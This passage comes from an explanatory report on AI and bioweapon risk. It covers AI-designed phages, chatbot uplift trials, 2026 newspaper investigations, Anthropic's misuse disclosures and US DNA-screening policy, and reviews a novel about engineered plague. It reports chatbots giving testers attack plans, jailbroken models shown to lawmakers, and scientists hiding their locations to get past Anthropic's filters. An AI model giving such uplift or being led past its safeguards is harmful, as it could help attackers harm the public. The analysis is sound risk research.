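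Casagrande's box of test tubes had also exposed a weakness in screening, but no fix came with it. This time Microsoft announced the weakness and the fix in the same headline. A story that mentions only the weakness overstates the danger, though ending with the 97% figure understates it. Some designs still got through, suppliers who don't use the improved software gain nothing from it, and the design programs of 2023 to 2025 have stronger successors.

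### The viruses that AI designed

A study published in *Science* on 6 August 2026 attracted far more attention. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues report the first complete, working virus genomes designed by AI. The viruses were bacteriophages, which infect only bacteria, and the team hopes to use them against infections that antibiotics no longer cure. It had posted an early version of the paper online in September 2025.

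Zimmer (2026), in *The New York Times*, explains that the team's AI model, Evo, learns patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. The team trained Evo on about nine trillion letters of DNA, then on ΦX174, a virus that infects the bacterium *E. coli*, and about 15,000 related viruses. As a precaution, they left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. Evo then generated about 700,000 candidate genomes. The researchers made the 285 that looked most promising and put them into bacteria, and 16 produced working viruses. Some of the 16 multiplied faster than ΦX174, and a mixture of them overcame bacteria that had become resistant to it.

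Some accounts made the process sound more reliable than it was. Only 16 of the 285 AI-designed genomes produced a working virus, but Stanford University's *AI designs a novel E. coli killer* (2026) describes nearly 300 phages, which the researchers narrowed down to 16 exceptional ones. *Scientific American* likewise credited the AI with nearly 300 phages, although it added that only 16 were viable. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, the phage researcher Simon Jackson points out that half of the working viruses had picked up mutations, which suggests that natural evolution helped finish the designs.

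The headlines emphasized danger. Kovac's *AI just created a virus not found in nature* said the work could lead to new medicines and "may pose immense danger to human health", and its full headline added that scientists were worried. Sample's *Guardian* story, *Safety fears as scientists make first viruses designed by AI* (2026), also ran in the *Irish Examiner*. Shanklin's *AI is now making new viruses* (2026) had the subtitle "What could possibly go wrong?" Axios' *Now AI can create new viruses* (2026) called the study a possible first step towards a "nightmare scenario" of unstoppable pathogens, and the Washington Examiner's *New AI-generated viruses spark biosafety fears* (2026) mentioned the next global pandemic in its first sentence. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, said the new viruses were harmless to humans, then discussed superintelligent AI and the end of humanity.

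The worry that reporters described also appeared in the same issue of *Science*, where Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins wrote that the ability to compose viral genomes with AI "now exists; the governance to safely steer it does not." They praised the team's precaution but warned that others could partly undo it, though they did not know how easily. Their concern was what other people might do with later models. *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*, from Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, also separates that future risk from the study's results and states that the study does not show that AI can design a pandemic virus.

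Zimmer wrote one of the more careful accounts, telling readers early on that the viruses were no threat to people. But Zimmer seems to have misread the new federal research policy, giving smallpox as an example of an "entity of concern", which the Congressional Research Service takes to mean a country or institution.

Anyone can download Evo 2, the version described in Stanford's announcement. Its creator, Brian Hie, told the university that open access speeds up research, that existing pathogens are easier to get than new designs, and that the same tools will help defend against them. His comparison between existing pathogens and new designs is reasonable for now, because about one design in 18 worked for a virus that scientists have studied for nearly a century, but it will weaken if the success rate rises.

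### Who would gain most from AI?

People who think the knowledge barrier is falling rely mainly on the simpler kinds of evidence, such as exam scores and the fourfold gain that Zhang and colleagues found. Harvard's Belfer Center considers the falling barrier the most immediate risk, because chatbots and open-source tools can replace know-how that once took decades of experience. The SecureBio and RAND analysis also supports this view, because advice is the part of the problem that AI companies are improving fastest.

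Others think that laboratory skill still decides who succeeds. They can point to the Active Site trial, in which only 5.2% of chatbot users finished the tasks, even though somebody else had equipped the laboratory. The physicist Jordi García Ojalvo adds, in the Science Media Centre's collection, that scientists have to test AI-designed genomes one by one, which he thinks makes these genomes less of a risk than ordinary chatbots. The evidence from 2025 better supports the view that skill is decisive, but it comes from models that are now old. Repeating the trial with current models would help to settle the matter. If beginners got accurate advice and still rarely finished, the obstacle would be their lack of laboratory skill.

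Jason Kaelber (2026), who uses AI to engineer viruses for medical purposes, argues in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that AI design tools already let moderately skilled people change existing viruses in dangerous ways. More of their designs now work, so a small team can do what once took a large one, though it would still need laboratory supplies. He rejects both the idea that AI will soon invent a civilisation-ending virus and the idea that it adds nothing to what the best humans can do. He thinks the best protection is to prepare for pandemics of known viruses.

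Some evidence suggests that trained people gain more from AI, perhaps because an expert can spot a wrong answer and ignore it. In OpenAI's trial of January 2024, the biologists improved more than the students. In a later trial, which Anthropic published in 2026 with its model Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 without it, though the judges found no plan fully workable.

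This could matter more than help for beginners, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose there are a million beginners and 10,000 experts, and one person in a million in each group attempts an attack in a given year. If AI raises a beginner's chance of success from zero to one in 10,000, it adds an average of 0.0001 successful attacks a year. If it raises an expert's chance from 1% to 3%, it adds 0.0002, twice as many, even though the group is a hundredth of the size. Help for beginners would add more attacks than help for experts if it raised a beginner's chance above one in 5,000.

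None of the trials measures how many people would attempt an attack. Kaelber opens with Anthropic's September 2026 disclosure of five cases in which users hid their countries while asking Claude for help making pathogens or toxins more harmful. These cases are a reason for concern, but people also hide their location to use a service that is unavailable where they live, and some legitimate research involves similar questions. The larger gap in the evidence concerns experts, because the published laboratory trials have tested only beginners.

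## The 2026 newspaper investigations of chatbots and the response in Washington

Trials measure how much a chatbot helps volunteers, but not what a determined expert can get from it or how many of its ordinary users ask about weapons. In 2026 two American newspapers and an AI company published evidence on both points. On 29 April *The New York Times* reported on more than a dozen conversations between scientists and chatbots. In July *The Wall Street Journal* reported on members of the public who had asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons, and in September Anthropic described five cases from its own records. The White House issued a long-overdue policy on buying synthetic DNA in November, but the campaign for such rules began long before the articles were published.

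### The New York Times investigation

The article opens on a summer evening in 2025, when David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who has advised the federal government, was testing a chatbot. An AI company had hired him to test it before its release. The chatbot gave him a plan for a biological attack, including points he had not thought to ask about, and he was so shaken that he went for a walk.

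Hardly anyone can check Relman's story. He had signed a confidentiality agreement and would not name the company, and he asked the *Times* to withhold the pathogen's name and other details for fear of inspiring an attack. These are good reasons for silence, but they leave readers with only his word for how good the plan was. He is well qualified to judge the microbiology, but that doesn't establish whether the whole plan would have worked, and nobody could ethically test it. The company added some safeguards after his tests, though he thought them insufficient.

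The transcripts are better evidence, because the *Times* could show them to other people. Several came from Kevin Esvelt, who had helped prepare the 2023 box of test tubes and has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI. A Midwestern scientist who asked for anonymity supplied an 8,000-word answer from a Google research tool. He said it contained errors but could still have significantly helped someone with bad intentions.

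People who were looking for alarming answers chose these conversations, and readers do not learn how many harmless ones they left out. A chatbot that gives 15 dangerous answers has failed half the time if the tester asked 30 questions, but once in 200 times if the tester asked 3,000. The 15 transcripts could look the same in either case. The lower rate would still worry a safety engineer, because an attacker can also keep asking, but it would mean that the safeguards usually work.

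The *Times* gave the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins called some of the strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert who once worked in one of the country's most secure laboratories, thought the practical details could help skilled biologists refine a plan. Gustavo Palacios, a virus expert at Mount Sinai in New York, compared making a virus to taking apart a Swiss watch and putting it back together. He doubted that an amateur could do it but, like Kuhn, was concerned about experienced people.

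These comments fit trial evidence that trained people may gain more from AI than beginners do. But the *Times* also reported that dozens of experts thought AI, along with other technologies, had raised the risk "by expanding the pool of people who could cause harm". That claim is mainly about people who previously could not have caused such harm. The transcripts are poor evidence for it because the people asking the questions were scientists.

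Anthropic, Google and OpenAI replied that the conversations did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Google added that its biologists had found only public information in Esvelt's chats with an older model, and that its newest models would refuse the more serious requests. The companies have an obvious interest in saying so, and the *Times* disclosed an interest of its own, a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI. Experts cannot settle the disagreement by judging how good the chatbots' answers are, because the same information may be easy to find in a library. Settling it would require a comparison with internet search, which the 2023 demonstrations also lacked.

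The New York Times reporters give their main caveat in the seventh paragraph, where they note that the world has seen only a few dozen fairly small biological attacks since 1970 and that a major catastrophe "remains unlikely, most experts say". In the next paragraph they return to the possibility of millions of deaths. They give one sentence in the first half to the sceptics' view that making a deadly virus takes years of hands-on experience, but mention only near the end that a trial had found chatbots of limited help to novices with the full range of work.

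An attack can be unlikely even if AI has made it much more likely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, for example, experts estimated a fivefold increase in risk, which still left a major epidemic improbable. The *Times* gave no such figures, so its readers had to guess how large an increase the experts meant.

The article describes one apparent attempt by a real attacker. In August 2025 police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a physician whom they accused of plotting for the Islamic State group and trying to extract a toxin. A lead investigator told the *Times* that the physician had sought advice from ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search. OpenAI responded that, judging by public reports, the information was already online. The alleged plot involved a toxin, as did the other recent cases in the University of Maryland's database. The case is evidence that a would-be attacker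 may consult a chatbot, but not that the chatbot helped him.

The investigation is a more careful threat assessment than *The Cobra Event* or the Dark Winter script. It gives the historical record and an overall judgement of likelihood, and it quotes people who disagree, but it includes little about the steps between a frightening chatbot answer and a working weapon.

### How the caveats disappeared

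Other outlets shortened the article and often cut the qualifications first. In *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*, the Israeli news site Ynet reported that several experts consider the risk "no longer theoretical", a phrase that does not appear in the *Times* article. Ynet kept the point that chatbots might be especially dangerous when trained people use them.

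Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reduced the investigation to one sentence in his *Fortune* article, *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*. He wrote that experts had found that public AI models could provide information on how to create and spread biological weapons. He left out the companies' replies and the judgement that a catastrophe remains unlikely, but he did report that biological agents account for only 0.02% of terrorist attacks in one historical study.

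The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also recorded the investigation in its monitor of news reports about harm from AI, which separates "incidents", where harm has occurred, from "hazards", where it might. Its entry, *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons*, classifies the *Times* article as an incident and lists death and injury among the types of harm, although the article reported no deaths or injuries from a weapon made with a chatbot's help. The entry cites the arrest in India as "realized harm or at least direct facilitation of harm", which stretches the category to include a plot that the police say they stopped.

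An AI system wrote both the summary and the explanation. The page discloses this and warns readers not to report the contents as the OECD's official view, but someone who downloads the data to count incidents could easily miss both notices. The OECD's monitor later gained a second entry, *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026), about the *Wall Street Journal*'s report. A count of such entries partly measures how often newspapers write about the subject, so a politician who cites a rising count as evidence of rising danger may unknowingly be citing an increase in press coverage.

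### What ChatGPT's users asked

The *Journal* published its report on 25 July 2026. Pearl (2026) summarised it for the technology site Gizmodo in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*. According to Pearl, the *Journal*'s sources included current and former employees of the leading AI companies. The sources described hundreds of people around the world who had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. These were apparently real users rather than testers. Scientists and defence experts later examined ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI told the *Journal* that most of the queries concerned poisons.

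Poison can kill a family but does not start an epidemic, so a headline about hundreds of people seeking biological weapons describes a much greater danger than a report of hundreds of people who mostly asked about poisons.

The report also covered how OpenAI had handled what it knew. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that the company classed GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025, because it might help people with limited education create biological hazards, and lowered the rating that autumn. Some users received instructions that employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. Executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not notify the authorities, according to the OECD's entry.

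Retellings again left out qualifications. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) reports that hundreds of users asked and the chatbot gave "detailed, workable answers", as if all of them had received one. On the Russian state news site Vesti, Захарова (2026), in *ChatGPT учил пользователей создавать биологическое оружие, пишет WSJ* ("ChatGPT taught users to make biological weapons, writes WSJ"), also omitted the word "some", as well as OpenAI's statement about poisons. By contrast, the subheading of Pearl's article suggests that reliable books are probably more dangerous than AI models for now, which is plausible for a patient reader but less so for someone who does not know which book to open.

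Hundreds of users is a small share of ChatGPT's total, which was about 700 million a week in August 2025. At that size, 700 such people would have been one in a million. The true number could be higher, because OpenAI can only count the queries it detects. A rise in the count may therefore mean that detection has improved. The number of people who meant to hurt anyone could be far lower, since students, novelists and curious people also ask about poisons, and it is seldom possible to tell from a log of questions which users are dangerous.

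### Anthropic's five cases

The *Journal* had relied on insiders, but in September the AI company Anthropic itself published evidence that people might be misusing its products to develop biological weapons. Its report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), also covers hacking, fraud, surveillance and conventional weapons. Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no private company had made such evidence public before.

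In all five biological cases, the users were scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service, and they had concealed their locations. Three cases involved research on viruses and two involved toxins or venoms. Anthropic was worried by the combination of the subject, the concealment and the institutions behind the work, one of which was military.

The amount of help varied widely. In the first case, Anthropic's filters blocked the original requests for help with a grant application to study changes that could make a virus more harmful. The company banned the accounts, but the operator of the service behind them was back within days. In the second, the filters confined a bird flu researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. In the third, the much stronger Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour. The filters allowed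 this because the project aimed to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. The two toxin projects went ahead largely unhindered. One was explicitly a search for painkillers and other medicines. In the other, the researcher told Claude to keep the identities of the substances vague in progress reports.

Anthropic described the people involved as working scientists and added, "We do not assert that they intended harm". It withheld their names, institutions and countries. It searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considered adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic concluded that the cases did not show an imminent biological threat from Claude's help, but that researchers linked to states of concern were routinely evading its controls.

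The press reaction was less restrained. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* states that researchers used the models "to develop biological weapons", which Anthropic did not claim. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* has a similar headline but quotes Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, calling the matter "an incredibly nuanced situation". The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* keeps the word "possible", but "blocked" overstates what happened in the cases where Claude did much of the work. The article also quotes Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release and called the cases "chilling examples".

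A short summary can keep the report's caveats. In November the Congressional Research Service summarized the report in two sentences, one of which repeated that the users were working scientists and that Anthropic did not claim they had meant harm.

The three disclosures are evidence about different people, and each leaves a different question open.

| | Who asked | What the evidence shows | What remains unknown |
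|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts in the *Times* | Experts looking for weaknesses | What a chatbot will tell a skilled and persistent person | Whether attackers ask such questions, and whether a search engine would do as well |
| Queries in the *Journal* | Members of the public | Some people ask, and some get usable answers | Why they asked, and whether anyone acted on the answer |
| Anthropic's cases | Trained scientists, some with suitable laboratories | How professionals use AI in research that could also help make weapons | Whether anyone wanted a weapon |

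Expert testing mainly helps estimate the chance that an attacker completes the planning steps. Evidence about users helps estimate how many people might try, which laboratory trials cannot measure. Neither is a count of actual attempts. Anthropic's cases come closest to the danger that specialists take most seriously, a state programme with money and trained staff, but such a programme also needs a chatbot least.

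Anthropic had a commercial interest in its conclusions. It argued that companies should offer their most advanced biological tools only to approved users and should keep enough data to detect misuse. Both policies suit a large company that already has the staff to vet its customers. But Anthropic also revealed that people had repeatedly got past its controls, which reflects poorly on its products.

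### The bill, the briefing and the open letter

While journalists were writing about chatbots, Congress was considering a law on DNA synthesis screening. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the idea of screening to 2002, when scientists chemically synthesised poliovirus, and describes the practices that followed as a series of reactions by government and private organisations. A January 2026 briefing by the advocacy group ARI (2026) lists earlier support for mandatory screening: five Republicans and five Democrats in Congress had written to the White House to request it, and the administration's AI Action Plan had included gene synthesis screening.

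In February 2026 Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act in the Senate. It would make sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA check their orders and their customers, with exemptions for products that are clearly harmless. The *Times* investigation appeared more than two months later, so it could not have prompted the bill.

On 22 April, before the article was published, researchers from a Department of Homeland Security centre on terrorism had also let some House members question AI models whose safeguards had been removed. *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of 'Jailbroken' AI* (2026), a Politico account reprinted by the House Committee on Homeland Security, reports that the committee's chairman asked how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. Attendees told reporters that the session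 dealt largely with bombings and mass shootings, so it is better evidence of general alarm about AI than of concern about pathogens.

The open letter appeared five weeks after the *Times* article, late on the evening of 3 June, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). Two think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for Progress, organised it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists among the signatories the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with Nobel laureates, former national security officials and leaders of American companies that make DNA. The signatories asked Congress to require screening and to make sellers keep records that could help investigators after an attack.

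The letter was worded cautiously, describing "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons "will meaningfully erode". *Fortune*'s headline described the executives as warning that AI "is making it too easy to design and create bioweapons", which presented a possible future development as a present fact.

One signatory, Christine Wormuth, explained her support by writing that AI now outperforms many virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory skills. Wormuth heads the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, and was evidently relying on exam results like those behind the 94% figure. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator, wrote to the White House science office on 24 June to ask whether the administration had replaced the 2024 screening framework and, if not, when it expected to (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026).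 His footnotes cite the open letter, Microsoft's study of screening software and the 2022 paper on toxic molecules, but no newspaper. The 2022 paper dealt only with chemicals, although Ossoff's letter was about DNA.

### The overdue screening policy

The policy Ossoff asked about was almost a year overdue. President Trump's May 2025 order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the 2024 screening framework. More than a year after the order, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a health department web page, still carried a notice that a new version would follow.

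Part of the explanation is that the White House had lost its experts on the subject. *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*, an August 2026 *Washington Post* report carried by the *Philadelphia Inquirer*, describes a biosecurity staff that numbered up to 30 under President Biden and later shrank until, at times, nobody worked on the subject full-time. It also describes a renewed effort. OpenAI had briefed the White House and half a dozen agencies on biological risks, and Politico had reported a new initiative involving the White House cybersecurity office and a senior health official. A White House official denied that the administration had neglected the problem and said it had been developing policy for over a year.

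On 5 November the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its main provisions.

- Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and the machines that make them from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.
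- Benchtop machines, which print DNA inside a laboratory, must refuse jobs that approved software has not authorised, apart from limited offline use.
- Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years.

The government will phase in these rules by October 2027. They do not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A lone attacker, who is unlikely to hold a federal grant, would face a check only if the supplier chose to screen everybody. Many suppliers may do so, since one system for all customers is simpler to run, but those who sell only to private buyers have little reason to pay for screening.

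Specialists welcomed the policy with reservations. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, quotes the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy, who called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. He doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Esvelt thought the policy would make misuse harder but found some of its key terms vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that it does not cover the many benchtop machines already in use, and that people can alter microbes without ordering new DNA. She wanted more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural outbreaks.

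At the start of December 2026, the United States' screening policy covered only federally funded science, and no law required screening elsewhere. Only Congress can extend the rules to the whole market. When NTI wrote on 12 November, neither the Senate bill, S. 3741, nor a similar House bill, H.R. 10197, had passed. Both will lapse unless they are enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and NTI was already urging their sponsors to combine them into a single bill for the next Congress.

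### Who gains from regulating DNA sellers?

The executives who signed the open letter were asking Congress to regulate a different industry. A duty to screen DNA orders would not hinder a rival AI company, so it is hard to credit the hostile interpretation given in Improve the News' *AI CEOs Back DNA Rules to Limit AI-Aided Bioweapons Risk*, that the letter was a power grab by AI giants to crush competition. The more serious charge is that the executives were diverting attention from themselves. If their products make biological weapons easier to build, a DNA law would leave other companies to pay for prevention, and perhaps to take the blame if it failed. As the Congressional Research Service notes, the November policy does put duties on DNA suppliers and their customers and not necessarily on AI developers.

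But the DNA makers had also asked for the rules. Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies signed the letter, and Ansa's chief executive, Gammack, argued against relying on voluntary checks in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. These companies would benefit from a law that made every seller pay for screening, because a seller that already does so loses business to one that skips it. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026), a policy brief from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, lists regulatory capture among the dangers, meaning that established companies might shape the rules to suit themselves. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) argues that uniform standards would prevent this, but it draws on interviews with gene synthesis companies and with scientists who had publicly supported screening legislation. Small sellers worried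 about the cost might have answered differently.

The sellers' support shows that AI companies were not forcing rules on an unwilling industry, but it doesn't prove that screening is enough. The best argument for screening is that it works the same way whether the buyer learned what to order from ChatGPT, from an open model that nobody can withdraw or from a textbook. Not every signatory wanted to leave AI companies out of regulation. In the same month, Anthropic proposed that governments require developers of the most advanced models to test for catastrophic risks, publish the results and answer to a government agency. Congress could adopt both ideas, and the best test of the executives' motives will be whether they still support rules for AI after a DNA law passes.

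### What moved Washington

The newspapers' influence on the November policy is hard to find in the record. Trump had ordered the policy almost a year before the *Times* investigation, and it came out more than six months after the article. The policy also does not match the article's emphasis. The *Times* mentioned gaps in DNA screening but wrote mainly about chatbots' weak safeguards and cuts to federal expertise. A reader persuaded by the article would have asked first for stricter chatbots and more government scientists.

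There is much more evidence of organised advocacy. The think tanks behind the open letter had brought together AI companies, DNA makers and former officials, and the Institute for Progress published a strategy for DNA security in the same month. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written for the non-profit Sentinel Bio, describes that strategy's targets for 2030, such as screening by more than 80% of the companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop machines. Hopkins attributes the political momentum to national security concerns in both parties, industry support and incidents related to biosecurity. ARI's list of allies was complete before the year's main newspaper stories appeared, which supports the advocates' account, although advocates tend to notice the effects of advocacy.

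New AI abilities probably explain the White House's change of mood. The *Post* reported that officials had wanted to remove obstacles to AI until the spring of 2026, when a new generation of models proved able to break into computer networks. They then accepted government oversight of unreleased models, which they had previously rejected. AI systems caused a series of hacking incidents over the following months. *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report in which a safety expert warned of "a 'Mythos' moment for AI and Bio", referring to the Anthropic model that had shown how well AI could find flaws in software. Hacking is weak evidence about biology, because a program can attack a computer without anyone handling a living organism. It was still persuasive, because officials had seen one warning about AI come true and had reason to take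 the next more seriously.

The investigations may still have helped keep attention on the subject. *Fortune* used the *Times* article to explain the open letter to its readers, and Relman, who had featured in the opening of that article, told the *Post* in August that he was "getting very frustrated". If the coverage had a direct effect, it was more likely on the AI companies, as Esvelt had hoped. He told the *Times* that companies cannot fix a danger unless an expert warns them about it. The companies were also under pressure to relax their restrictions. In August, Anthropic loosened the biological restrictions on its most powerful model after scientists complained that they were blocking legitimate work.

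## Annie Jacobsen's Biological War

Annie Jacobsen's *Biological War: A Scenario* (2026) came out on 28 July, three days after *The Wall Street Journal*'s report on ChatGPT's users. Jacobsen is an American investigative journalist who writes about weapons and government secrets. Both this book and her previous one, *Nuclear War: A Scenario* (2024), were bestsellers. Newspapers that year had mostly asked what private individuals might do with a chatbot, but the catastrophe in Jacobsen's book starts with an accident at a government laboratory.

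### The plot and the history chapters

A scientist at Vector, Russia's virus institute in Siberia, has qualms about the work there and tries to destroy it, causing an explosion that releases an engineered form of pneumonic plague, which infects the lungs. Liptak recounts what follows in full in *Pathogen induced collapse*. Some tourists meet one of the scientists and travel home. Four days after the explosion, one infected traveller is dancing in a crowded Frankfurt club, because the germ makes its victims euphoric. Others carry it to Los Angeles, where health officials at first suspect a bad batch of drugs, and onto a cruise ship. American forces use deadly force against people fleeing the Dominican Republic. The president is soon in a bunker, and by the sixth day society has broken down. The few American survivors live in fortified strongholds. Russia hands out an antidote that saves lives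 but causes infertility and birth defects.

Between these scenes Jacobsen tells true stories, including those of the Ebola cases that reached the United States in 2014, several government war games, and a Soviet scientist who accidentally injected himself with Marburg virus in 1988. In *Nuclear War*, disaster follows because military systems work exactly as designed and leave no time to think. Liptak sees the opposite problem in *Biological War*, where gaps between organisations lead to disaster. Doctors misdiagnose the first patients, disease surveys leave out homeless people, and specialist military units need hours or days to get ready.

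### Records, interviews and invention

Jacobsen has no security clearance, and she said on the podcast *Into the Impossible* that she does not receive classified information. She lists her interviewees at the front of the book, puts their words in quotation marks and gives her other sources in notes, so a careful reader can trace most of the history.

The first two chapters, which Rowe (2026) reprinted in *FROM THE PAGE*, show how this works. They describe a secret meeting of Soviet weapons scientists at Obolensk, near Moscow, in 1989. The account of an animal test comes from Ken Alibek's memoir, and the reasons for the research come from the scientist Sergei Popov, in interviews with Milton Leitenberg. Jacobsen names both men, so readers know whose word they are taking. But she writes more boldly between the quotations, presenting a test on half a dozen rabbits, with a germ other than plague,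 as "the sought-after superweapon".

The main elements of the scenario have very different support.

| Element | What supports it | What is missing or invented |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion at Vector | A real explosion and fire there in September 2019 | The real one released no germ; the sabotage is fiction |
| Secret Russian weapons programme | Ample evidence for the Soviet one; the US State Department says Russia has one today | Public proof of what Russia is working on now |
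| Plague that turns antibiotics against the patient | Defectors' accounts of Soviet research | Public proof that anyone finished such a weapon |
| Plague that makes people sociable | An interview with a former US Army plague specialist | A first-hand witness |
| Government plans for national collapse | Interviews with former officials, and war games | Evidence that collapse is likely |
| Six-day timetable, Russian antidote, life afterwards | Nothing direct | Jacobsen made these up |

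The plague specialist Henry Heine told Jacobsen that the Army's research institute had learned that Soviet engineers were trying to make infected people euphoric. Heine is well qualified, but he was relaying others' findings. *The Spectator*'s reviewer wrote that Jacobsen "reports claims" about this, while the show notes for her interview with Jordan Harbinger state as fact that Soviet scientists did it.

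Jacobsen also goes further in interviews than her evidence allows. She told Bennett, a presenter on the American broadcaster PBS, that her book is "sold in the nonfiction department" and that the Soviets had created this weapon 40 years ago, "before genetic engineering", though her own first chapter dates genetic engineering to 1971. When Harbinger asked whether the Soviets had finished the weapon, she did not answer the question. She said instead that, according to the State Department, Russia had absorbed the old programme rather than dismantling it, which may well be true.

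Vector's role in the story is also partly fictional. The Los Angeles Times' *From bioweapons lab, a formula for peace* describes Vector as the Soviet Union's centre for research on viruses, but plague is caused by a bacterium. Jacobsen's own history places the Soviet work on plague genetics at Obolensk. Vector suits the story because it is famous and had a real explosion.

### Eleven new cases per patient

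The Spectator gives the fictional plague's rate of spread as 11, compared with two or three for early COVID-19. That is one more than the disputed rate in Dark Winter. Eleven is far too high for natural plague, though the usual estimates for measles among people without immunity are higher. In 2004, Raymond Gani and Steve Leach analysed past outbreaks of pneumonic plague and estimated an average rate of 1.3 before control measures. Others have estimated higher rates, but none close to 11.

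The figure is low partly because people with pneumonic plague soon become too ill to go out. Jacobsen's germ makes them euphoric, so they keep going out. The rate of spread she describes therefore depends heavily on this euphoria, which is the least well-documented feature of the weapon.

Even a rate of 11 does not produce her timetable through illness alone. Suppose 100 people carry the germ out of Russia and each patient takes two days to infect the next group, which is faster than natural plague usually spreads. After six days the total is

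100 × (1 + 11 + 11² + 11³) = 146,400 infections

At a rate of 1.3 it would be about 620. Nearly 150,000 infections with a deadly disease would be a terrible emergency, but they would be scattered among more than eight billion people, and most of the victims would have caught it only in the previous two days. At the same pace, the disease would need about two weeks to infect as many people as live in the United States. If civilisation ends on day six, fear has to cause most of the collapse.

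### Near-total lethality

Jacobsen is right that untreated pneumonic plague kills nearly everyone who catches it, and that antibiotics have to start within about a day of the first symptoms. In interviews she puts the untreated death rate at 100% and compares it with 1% for COVID-19. The comparison is unfair because the COVID-19 figure includes people who received medical care.

Treated plague is much less deadly. In 2017, Madagascar, one of the world's poorest countries, had more than 2,400 suspected or confirmed cases, about three-quarters of them pneumonic. About 9% of the patients died. Some of the suspected cases were probably other illnesses, so the true death rate may have been higher, but it was far below 100%.

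In the book, antibiotics fail to save people because they trigger a second disease. The fatality rate for untreated natural plague therefore cannot show how deadly the fictional weapon would be. That depends on whether antibiotics would reliably trigger the second disease in humans, and the public evidence is limited to defectors' accounts and animal tests. The Week's *Book reviews* summarises the columnist George Will as describing a "virus" with a 100% fatality rate, which gets the type of germ wrong and omits the word "untreated".

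Such a deadly germ could still spread widely if each patient infected enough people before dying. Untreated HIV kills almost everyone who has it but has spread around the world. This weakens the objection, sometimes raised by biologists, that the germ would burn out because it kills its hosts too quickly. Natural selection might eventually favour milder strains of an engineered germ, but the germ could kill a million people first.

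### The failure of containment

Jacobsen told *Into the Impossible* that officials could prevent the worst if they stopped the outbreak within 12 to 24 hours, but that 48 hours would be too late. Some of her evidence is strong. According to Harbinger's notes, the United States has only about 100 hospital beds for the most dangerous infections and a population of 340 million. She also reprints a March 2020 message in which the WHO wrongly insisted that COVID-19 was not airborne. If a government concealed an accident, that alone would use up the first day. In the novel-like part of the book, Russia blames contaminated meat from a market, which recalls both the argument about Wuhan and the Soviet explanation for the anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk.

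Yet most of the true stories in the book ended in containment. The 2019 explosion at Vector released nothing. The scientist who injected himself with Marburg died without starting an epidemic. In 2014 a traveller with Ebola infected two nurses in Texas, but both recovered and the disease spread no further there. At Sverdlovsk, where missing air filters let anthrax escape, at least 68 people died, according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, but they could not infect anyone else. These cases are good evidence that laboratories have accidents and that governments lie about them, but not that an accident will become a pandemic.

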